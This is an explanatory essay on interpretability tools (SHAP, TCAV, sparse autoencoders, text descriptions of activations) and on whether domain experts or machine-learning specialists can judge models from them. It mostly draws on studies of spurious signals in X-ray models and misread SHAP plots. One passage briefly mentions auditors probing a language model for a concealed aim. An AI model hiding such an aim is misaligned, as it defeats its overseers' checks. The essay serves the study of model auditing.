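# Who is qualified to judge a neural network from an explanation of it

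## What an explanation shows and what a verdict requires

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process has adjusted, not from rules that a programmer wrote. The X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 of these numbers, and nobody can work out a network's reasons by reading a list that long. Good test scores do not reveal its reasons either, because a network can score well by using something in the training data that has nothing to do with the task. Researchers have therefore built interpretability tools. These produce explanations, which are outputs meant to show why a network behaves as it does.

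Someone then has to read the explanation and reach a verdict, such as whether to accept a prediction or put a model into use. That reader could be a domain expert (a person trained in the field where the model is used, such as a radiologist), a machine-learning specialist (a person who builds, tests or studies models), a team of both, or an AI agent working alone. Which of them can judge reliably depends on what the explanation contains and how much the reader has to add to it.

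### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the software draws the scores as a heatmap, with higher scores shown brighter. Zech and colleagues, for example, trained a network to tell which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Its heatmaps were bright around a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the X-ray.

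SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. In an invented example, a bank's model uses two inputs, income and missed payments, and puts one applicant's risk of default at 50%, against an average of 10% for all applicants. The model's output would average 18% if only this applicant's income were known, and 30% if only the missed payments were known. If income is added first, it gets credit for 8 percentage points and missed payments get the other 32, but if missed payments are added first, each input gets 20. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 14 points to income and 26 to missed payments, which add up to the 40-point gap between this applicant and the average.

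Concept scores, by contrast, test an idea that the user supplies. In TCAV, for example, the user collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital's name tag. The software then finds the direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally for an input) that separates these images from others. The score is the share of images in a class for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class. A different method, training-point ranking, lists the training examples that most influenced a given prediction.

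A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not need a concept chosen in advance. It splits a network's activations into many unnamed features, most of them inactive on any given input. To interpret a feature, a person or a model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and notes what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) applied an SAE to chest X-rays and found features for orthopaedic rods and screws, for piercings, and for radiographs with an inverted colour scheme.

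The newest tools describe activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. One turns an activation into text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", the text for the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". These descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers advise reading for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring words.

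None of these tools fully establishes whether a network uses the information present in it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may represent an applicant's gender even if its score doesn't depend on it. An SAE feature or a sentence about an activation is evidence that something is present in the network. Attribution and concept scores are meant to measure whether the output depends on it, but they can be wrong.

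### Three verdicts

A doctor who decides whether to accept or overrule a model's output is reaching a verdict on one prediction. SHAP and heatmaps fit this use because they explain a single case. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) calls such explanations "local" and uses "global" for those that describe how a model works as a whole.

A verdict on a whole model is a decision about whether to deploy it. Readers often try to reach it from a set of local explanations, but the right verdict on a single output can differ from the right verdict on the model. A pneumonia model that uses the hospital as a cue may be right about one patient, whose doctor does well to accept the output, and still be unfit for use at other hospitals.

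The third task is to name a hidden behaviour. The reader does not know what to look for and must give a description instead of a yes or no. Asking the model may not help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether sentence-writing tools bring out knowledge that a model "can't or won't state when asked", such as the native language of someone who has written an essay in English. An auditor who suspects a language model of having a concealed aim faces a similar problem, with many more possible answers.

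### Four steps from display to decision

To reach any verdict, the reader has to read the display, infer what the model relies on, judge whether that reliance is a flaw, and decide what to do. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how the demands change from step to step. Its network estimates the age of a patient's bones from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of every child before puberty, so the tag alone was enough to identify that age group. The tag is a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

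Reading the display takes some technical knowledge, even when it is a picture. A heatmap explains the score for one class on one image, and the reader has to know which class. If none of the X-rays on the screen carries a tag, no heatmap can highlight one, and the reader can look through a hundred of them without seeing the problem. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to compute attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class associated with it. That advice helps only a reader who already has a suspicion, and their experiments focus on what happens when the reader has none.

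Even if the heatmap highlights the tag, the reader still has to establish that the network depends on it, and the direct way is to change the input and run the network again. Adebayo and colleagues measure this dependence with a "spurious score". They take X-rays that have no tag and that the network does not assign to the pre-puberty class, add the tag, and measure how often the network switches to that class. They classify a model as spurious if the score is above 0.85 for any of the signals they tested, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for all of them. This test is a machine-learning specialist's work, and a radiologist without access to the model cannot do it.

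The same caution applies to explanations in words. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a lead, searched the training data, and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

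The specialist can now report that the tag affects the network's estimate, but judging whether it should requires medical knowledge. Radiologists estimate bone age from the shape and fusion of the bones in the hand and wrist, and a tag records only where someone took the picture. Adebayo and colleagues write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to call a signal spurious.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize this point in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Methods such as SHAP compute explanations from the model's answers alone, without using the correct answers. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can improve a reader's understanding of how the model answers. However, once the reader has seen the model's prediction, the explanation cannot improve their understanding of the correct answer or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring knowledge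 of the task. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort articles by topic. A highlight on the word "basketball" teaches the alien that the model links this string of symbols to the sports category, but the alien still can't tell whether the link is correct.

The proof assumes that the prediction is already the best the model can do, so its explanation contains no unused clue to a better answer. It also considers only one case at a time and an ideally rational reader. It therefore shows what a reader without task knowledge cannot learn from an explanation, but leaves open how much real experts learn from one.

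Chen and colleagues say task knowledge can help a reader judge relevance (whether an input should count at all) or mechanism (whether it pushes the answer in the right direction). Both judgements can be wrong. In a model that detects fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" came out as important. This was partly an accident of the data, because the fake reviews were written for Chicago hotels. But people who invent a stay also tend to leave out details such as the street or the neighbourhood, so part of the signal may be a real mark of deception. An expert who rejects everything surprising would discard that part along with the accident.

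### When the flaw is harder to see

The hospital tag is an easy case because almost anyone can work out that a name tag does not reveal a child's age. For tasks most people can do, such as recognising objects in photographs, the machine-learning specialist also knows the right answers and doesn't need a domain expert. But real medical data contain signals that a medical expert can judge better than a machine-learning specialist can.

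Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The share of images labeled positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the combined images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network could pick up the same shortcut, since the team's hospital classifier correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images. A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* similarly reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source.

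Testing at an outside hospital exposes that kind of shortcut without any explanation. It may not expose a shortcut based on medical practice, which can be similar everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on the X-ray. A network that relies on drains will do well wherever doctors use them, but it will miss the patient who has just arrived in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain yet, and who needs the diagnosis most. A reader without clinical training may find a heatmap over the drain reassuring, because it highlights something medical inside the chest that is associated with the disease. The portable scanner is a more ambiguous case. Many of the portable scans at Mount Sinai were of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the type of scanner does carry information about how ill someone is. Whether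 a pneumonia model may use that information depends on what the hospital wants the model for.

The knowledge this step requires need not come from a person. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on 1,152 X-rays in which the presence of a drain predicted the label perfectly. Its accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of four patient groups (with or without a collapsed lung, with or without a drain), against 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 label SAE features and score each from 0 to 10 for how spurious it was, with no radiologist involved in the scoring. Drains scored 9, as did a feature labelled "Top image border with burned-in portable/upright text and side markers". Training the classifier to ignore the high-scoring features matched the balanced result, and in several cases beat it. The improved accuracy is good evidence that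 the scores were useful as a group, though it does not confirm each of them.

Deciding what to do draws on both kinds of knowledge and on facts about where the model will be used. Cropping the corners of the images to remove the metal token, as a clinician might suggest, would fail because other parts of an image also reveal its source. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The remaining options are to retrain on better balanced data, limit the model to certain patients, or withhold it. Choosing among them requires knowing the harm each kind of error does and what the hospital would do without the model.

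In practice, one group often draws inferences from an explanation and another makes the judgement. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who read importance plots easily but lack the context that guides decisions. They hand the plots to clinicians or road-safety managers, who have that context but know little about the statistics. This account is based on project experience and a reading of the literature, not on an experiment, but it fits the division between inference and judgement.

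### Describing readers by what they know

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against sorting people by job title, as we would if we left reading and inferring to the engineer and judging to the doctor. One scheme it criticizes, which Hong and colleagues drew from interviews with 22 practitioners, divides people into model builders, breakers and consumers. "Consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who know very different things, and "breaker" covers domain experts, product managers and auditors. Scales from novice to expert have a similar weakness, because they leave out what people learn from practice and from their own lives.

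Suresh and colleagues replace the titles with a grid. One side has three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. The other side has three contexts: machine learning, the data domain, and the milieu, by which they mean the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model. Filled in for the bone-age network, the grid could look like this:

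| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training and attribution | Running SHAP or TCAV from a standard toolkit | A sense of which heatmaps have misled before |
| Data domain | Anatomy and the theory of bone growth | Taking and reading X-rays | Memories of unusual patients |
| Milieu | Research on who gets access to which hospital | Familiarity with other AI systems in daily life | Values, and experience of being a patient |

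The grid lets us ask which cell a given verdict requires. A professor of radiology and a technician both belong to the data domain, but the technician, who puts the metal token on the patient, may recognise it sooner on a heatmap. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, a fact no textbook contains. The grid also helps in choosing participants for an experiment. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could replace doctors who are hard to recruit, since both have formal medical knowledge. That seems reasonable for judging whether a drain is a symptom or a treatment, but doubtful for anything that depends on how a particular ward works.

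They also separate what people know from what they need to do. When they coded 58 papers on interpretability against their list of tasks, assessing the reliability of a given prediction appeared in 5, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour in 8, and understanding a model's strengths and limitations in 5. These three tasks are close to the verdicts on single predictions and whole models. The most common task, in 11 papers, was understanding how different factors influence the output. By that count, the field had paid more attention to what a model relies on than to whether the reliance is acceptable. The researchers chose the sample themselves, so the counts are a rough guide.

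The framework describes readers but sets no threshold for how much knowledge in a cell is enough, and Suresh and colleagues did not test whether people with more of that knowledge reach better verdicts.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To find that out, an experimenter has to know the right verdict and count how often readers reach it. Four fractions summarize most of the results. The table gives invented counts for a reader who judges 40 models and, separately, 100 individual predictions.

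| What the reader judged | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound models | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong predictions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right predictions | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of flawed models that the reader rejects: 14/20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that the reader rejects: 5/20, or 25%. Neither means much alone, because a reader who rejects every model has a hit rate of 100%. (How far to trust a single rejection depends as well on how common flawed models are.)

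For individual predictions, the corresponding measures are overreliance and under-reliance. Overreliance is the share of wrong predictions that the reader accepts, here 12/20, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right predictions that the reader rejects, here 8/80, or 10%. This reader makes the correct choice in 80 cases out of 100, the same as if they had accepted every prediction. Overall accuracy does not show that the reader, even with the explanation, caught only 8 of the model's 20 mistakes.

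For hidden behaviours, a hit means that the reader correctly names the behaviour, and a false alarm means that the reader reports a flaw in a model that has none. Experimenters usually train the behaviour into the model themselves so that they have a known answer to check against. They also have to decide how closely a description must match the behaviour to count as a hit.

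## How well machine-learning specialists read explanations of models

Experiments since 2020 have found that machine-learning specialists often misread tools such as SHAP, which are used to infer what a model relies on, and feel confident while doing so. This happens even though they know how training works and many of them already use these tools.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they face in their daily work. The researchers then built six such problems into an exercise and watched eleven data scientists work through it.

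### Six planted problems

The exercise used 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant received the data, the trained model, an interpretability tool and ten questions. Five participants used SHAP, which explained a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each input, so plots of these contributions show how the model works without a second explanation method. Everyone also got a printed tutorial on the plots and the mathematics behind them.

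| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for ways to improve the model, based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 |
| Missing values | Changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, once as a category and once as a number | 3 |
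| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four bands, such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 |

On average, each participant noticed 2.5 problems. Kaur and colleagues scored leniently, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion and for any call for more tests. The two problems noticed most often are also weak evidence about the tools. A data scientist doesn't need a SHAP plot to doubt that a model from 1994 still works, and the question about it was close to a hint. The other four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases.

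On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The missing values show how someone can see a problem and still accept it. The change to the data made the predicted chance of a high income jump at age 38. One participant noticed the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" But the model had learned the error from the data, so the agreement showed only that SHAP had described the model correctly.

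### The same plots with the wrong names

Eleven people at one company are too few for precise estimates, so the researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Respondents could not run code, but they saw the plots, a tutorial and the output of common commands. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names in the plots so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

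Respondents who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of the content. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and few respondents in any group voiced suspicion of the data, the model or the tool. The rearrangement also did not significantly change how ready for deployment they thought the model was. Across all groups, 18.3% gave a low rating for deployment, 14.2% gave a neutral one, and the remaining two-thirds or so thought the model was ready. The planted problems were present in every group, so even respondents who saw the correct names had reason to doubt that the model was ready.

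Many respondents justified their ratings by citing their general experience with models, or accuracy figures that looked good. Others made up reasons for what they saw. One thought the model was right to link being widowed with a high income, because widowed people are more likely to inherit. Another, who had seen the rearranged names, wrote that the link between high income and being white, married and college-educated "makes actual sense". Most people have ideas about who earns what, so they can easily explain almost any plot on this subject.

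The survey also included questions about what the plots measured. Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score axis on explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half showed no understanding of the axis, and these respondents often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the labels in the data. Writing a definition is hard, and someone who cannot do it may still use a plot sensibly, but mistaking a score for a prediction is a more basic error.

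Respondents who used the GAM read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. They also doubted the model more when the names were wrong. The two groups saw different software and different underlying models, so the method may not account for the whole difference. A GAM's plots also describe only the GAM itself and can't help someone who has to judge an existing neural network.

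### What a SHAP value leaves out

Some misreadings come from the way the software draws the plot. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested people with a background in machine learning or data science. They found that SHAP plots show long bars even when every contribution is small, because the scale changes from plot to plot. Eight participants said this had misled them. Many of the eleven data scientists in the 2020 study had also missed differences in scale between plots.

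A more serious misreading concerns what would happen if an input changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has a single input, *x*, and gives each person a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)². In the population, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets a score of 2. Since *x* is the only input, SHAP gives it credit for the full difference from the average, +2.

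This person's score is already 2, the highest the model can give. Raising *x* would lower it, to 1 at *x* = 2 and −2 at *x* = 3. But a person hoping for a higher score would naturally conclude that raising *x* would help, because their *x* is above average and its contribution is positive. The SHAP value is correct, but it compares this person with the average and does not show whether raising *x* would raise or lower the score.

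*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine lay readers about explanations of a credit decision. They generally understood what an explanation stated, but when they wanted to know something it did not contain, they often filled the gap with assumptions without noticing. Specialists can also make mistaken assumptions. The paper cites a study by Collaris and colleagues in which practitioners' expectations of such explanations did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods.

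Redundant inputs, which only three of the eleven data scientists noticed, can change a SHAP ranking even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the invented bank example above, SHAP gave 14 percentage points of an applicant's default risk to income and 26 to missed payments. Suppose that the bank's data now contain the missed payments twice, under different names. With three inputs there are six possible orders in which to add them:

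- Income gets 8 points in the two orders where it comes first and 20 in the other four, which averages to 16.
- Each copy of the missed payments gets 20 points in the two orders where it comes first, 32 in the one order where it follows income but precedes its twin, and nothing in the other three. This averages to 12.

The total is still 40, but income has moved from second place to first. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for versions of SHAP that account for correlations among the inputs. They point out that in a discrimination audit, if a sensitive characteristic perfectly matches a harmless-looking input, two auditors who include different inputs will get different figures for the same model. A specialist who knows this will look for duplicates before trusting a ranking, because the ranking doesn't show whether there are any.

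### Ready-made explanations and quick answers

The 2020 study had no group that worked without the tools, so it could not show whether the tools helped or harmed. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data, again with the altered ages and the redundant education column, and asked each of them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which ages had the highest chance of a high income. The control group worked in an ordinary coding environment, where participants had to find or write the code for most of the plots they wanted. The other four groups had ready-made explanations, either as fixed plots or in an interactive tool.

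| What participants had | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding environment | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM, fixed plots | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP, fixed plots | 42% | 4.6 |
| GAM, interactive tool | 41% | 3.3 |
| SHAP, interactive tool | 42% | 4.6 |

The scores of the groups with tools are even worse than they look, because two of the five possible answers to each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The researchers had designed two of the three wrong answers as traps. One matched whatever stood out most in the plot, and the other matched a common belief about income. All groups chose the third wrong answer, which had no such appeal, less often than chance would predict, so they were not simply guessing.

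Kaur and colleagues explain the result by "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. They had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. Participants reported more effort with these tools than with fixed plots, mostly because the tools were hard to use, but their answers were no better.

The control group could produce its own explanations, with some code and optional hints to help, so its lead does not show that specialists do better without explanations. The hints are unlikely to account for the lead, because users of the interactive tools opened at least as many. A more likely reason is that people who had to build their own plots read more documentation, wrote more code and thought about what they were plotting. But the control group also spent about four to six times as long on the questions, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of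 doing the work from that of taking more time.

Participants in the experiment who gave more correct answers tended to be less sure of them (a correlation of −0.25) and were more likely to think that the data contained errors. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, more accurate participants tended to be more confident that they understood the plots (a correlation of 0.49). This may be because the survey asked people to read facts off a plot, such as which input ranked third, whereas the later experiment mostly asked for conclusions about the data and the model. Specialists may be able to tell whether they have read a plot correctly but not whether they have drawn the right conclusion from it.

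### Newer tests

The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 study, Weber's *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), had a similar result. Weber planted two faults in a Californian housing dataset. He replaced the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive areas, and he swapped the names of longitude, an important input, and the number of households, an unimportant one. After the swap, a house's north–south position appeared to matter a great deal and its east–west position hardly at all, which anyone should find odd.

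The 21 participants used SHAP and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original, to look for faults. Two participants found one of the faults using SHAP, and one did so using LIME. The participants were still highly confident in the model and in their own understanding. Fourteen of the 21 were computer science students, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced professionals.

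Weber suspects that experienced users turn to these tools mainly to confirm problems they already believe exist. If so, the hardest case is a fault that nobody suspects, which Adebayo and colleagues tested in their blinded study of spurious signals.

Two studies touch on how well specialists read explanations, but neither settles the question. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that SHAP-style explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence but did not improve their performance. These analysts work with a model's output rather than build models. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compared ten experts with ten novices, but it was designed to assess the explanations' usability and participants' satisfaction with them, so it doesn't show which group read them more accurately.

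Nearly all of this evidence comes from small tables of data with named columns, and both of Kaur's studies used GAMs or collections of decision trees. SHAP plots look much the same when the model is a neural network, so specialists probably misread them in the same ways. It is less clear how far the results apply to researchers who audit language models, because their tools are very different.

### What experience improves

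Experience seems to help people read the plots. In the 2020 survey, respondents who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, answered more of the factual questions about the plots correctly. They were also more doubtful about the model and less willing to deploy it, but these last two effects were small. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. Some respondents did not fit the trend. One with two months of experience was worried by the jump in income around age 38, while another with four years saw no "red flags" in plots with the wrong names.

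Jalali and colleagues found that the benefit of experience depends on the tool. They asked 46 people to study explanations of a neural network that sorts homes by price. They replaced the names of the inputs with codes such as F1, because participants in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about inputs such as the crime rate instead of reading the plot. Among the 22 people who used SHAP, those with more experience interpreted the explanations better. Among the 24 who used LIME, people with little experience scored higher than the experienced ones, who had often answered faster and with more confidence. The groups were small, and the researchers do not say how strong either relationship was, so the reversal may be partly chance. The reversal does fit the 2024 finding that quick answers tend to be poor.

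Even with training in the field, participants had trouble using what they read. After studying three explained homes, they had to work out which of three price classes the network would choose for two new ones. The network misclassified both, so a participant could not succeed just by judging the price well. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 attempts and LIME users in 20 of 48, not far from the one in three that guessing would give. They improved to 23 and 31 once they had also seen explanations of errors and of similar homes that the network had put in a different class. (They were judging the same two homes again, so practice may explain part of the gain.)

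They also misjudged their own progress. In an earlier task about two other homes, the researchers asked 20 participants which home had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, and some said they had learned how to use the plots by the time they reached the second. None of the fifteen had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

The 2024 experiment found no effect of experience on people's habit of settling for a plausible answer. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were somewhat less likely to choose the answer that stood out in the plot, but their experience did not protect them from choosing answers that matched a common belief. One participant with a ready-made tool said they had mostly used common sense, since income rises with age, occupation and working hours. In the 2020 survey, familiarity with models sometimes encouraged people to trust their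 intuition over the plots.

A technical education can even create new reasons for misplaced trust. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each move, and one displayed a list of unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, estimates of the future reward each possible move would bring.

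Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. The people without an AI background could not understand them, and some took this as a sign of higher intelligence. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it as more intelligent. They assumed that the numbers came from a sound method and that an engineer could use them to diagnose the robot's failures.

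These rankings record the impressions of students rather than working specialists, so they do not show that an AI education makes people worse at judging models. But only a few of the students recognized the numbers as Q-values, although they had all recently taken exams on the technique that produces them. Even those few could not have diagnosed much from the numbers because, as Ehsan and colleagues point out, a Q-value shows how highly the robot rates a move but not how it arrived at that rating.

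## Finding a flaw that nobody has described in advance

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can check by adding the tag to some images and seeing whether the answers change. Without a particular suspicion to test, a person can only look through explanations and hope that a problem stands out. Ordinary testing helps little, because test images often contain the same accidental patterns as the training images, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

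In their bone-age study, Adebayo and colleagues measured how much explanations help in each of these situations. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis just before a hospital starts to use it. She does not know that the network relies on a tag in the X-rays.

### Building models with a known flaw

The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set they chose one class and altered its training images by pasting on a text tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one. (A person can see a blur, of course, but it is much easier to overlook.)

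They then trained networks on the altered images and calculated each network's spurious score. In symbols, the score is:

Score(*c*, *j*) = P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *f*(*x*) is the class that the network assigns to an image *x* without the signal, *x* + *c* is the same image with the signal *c* added, and *j* is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and 900 of them switch to pre-puberty when the researchers add the tag. The score is then 0.90, above the 0.85 threshold for a flawed network. The wide gap between this threshold and the 0.1 limit for a normal network keeps doubtful cases out of the comparison.

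### Three measures of an explanation

The researchers compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network using a standard index of visual similarity, *S*, which is close to 0 for two unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In the definitions below, *E*ₛ is a heatmap from the flawed network and *E*ₙ is one from the normal network, while *x*⁺ is an image with the signal and *x*⁻ is an image without it.

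- Detection of a known signal is *S*(*E*ₛ(*x*⁺), *G*), where *G* is an ideal heatmap that highlights the signal and nothing else. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern is *S*(*E*ₛ(*x*⁻), *E*ₙ(*x*⁻)). It represents a reader who doesn't know the signal and sees only images without it. A high value is bad, because the flawed network then looks like a sound one.
- False alarm is *S*(*E*ₙ(*x*⁺), *E*ₛ(*x*⁺)). A high value is bad here too, because the sound network's heatmap looks as suspicious as the flawed one's.

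The table gives the results on hand X-rays for two of the four heatmap methods. SmoothGrad averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network, discarding negative contributions.

| Measure | SmoothGrad, tag | SmoothGrad, blur | Guided Backprop, tag | Guided Backprop, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known signal | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
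| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Both methods highlight the tag fairly well when it is in the image. Neither is much help in detecting the blur, even though the researchers knew about it and gave the methods blurred images to explain.

Guided Backprop looks like the better method for the tag, but its heatmaps for the flawed and the normal network are also the most alike. An earlier paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), may explain why. When they replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed. A method this insensitive to the network can produce a clear picture without revealing much about the network.

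SmoothGrad's cause-for-concern score of 0.39 is harder to interpret. It means that the two networks' heatmaps differ noticeably even on untagged images. But an auditor usually has no sound network to compare with the flawed one, and the difference wouldn't point to the tag, which isn't in these images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the heatmap methods reveals an unknown signal.

The false alarms also affect readers who do have a suspicion. The researchers also compared the normal network's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap *G*. For dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.76 on the normal network and 0.71 on the flawed network, which did depend on the tag. A bright patch over a tag is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that a network relies on the tag.

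TCAV, which scores concepts that the user supplies, was less prone to false alarms. The researchers first tested six concepts that a radiologist would consider, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The scores for these did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks. Adding the tag or the stripes as a concept revealed that the flawed networks relied on it, but adding the blur did not reveal their reliance on blur.

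Training-point ranking could reveal all three signals, including the blur, but only to a reader who picks a test image containing the signal and notices that the top-ranked training images contain it too. A reader who suspects nothing might instead check what proportion of the top-ranked images belong to the right class. That proportion went up for flawed networks, so the check would make the reader more confident in the wrong model.

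### Two hundred readers, with and without a hint

A person might notice things that these image-similarity measures miss, so the researchers asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, a training-point ranking, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

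| What participants saw | No hint, normal model | No hint, flawed model | Hint, normal model | Hint, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without the hint, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed models. Each type of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and indicates indecision. With the hint, only the TCAV group's median fell below the middle, and the researchers limit this success to visible signals.

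The hint may also have helped the TCAV group less than it seems. It lowered the median for the flawed model from 3 to 2 and for the normal model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. Perhaps the hint made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

Thirty of the participants were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 described themselves as very familiar with the field, and the other 99 had little or no familiarity with it. The medians pool all these groups, so they don't show whether the researchers did better than the beginners.

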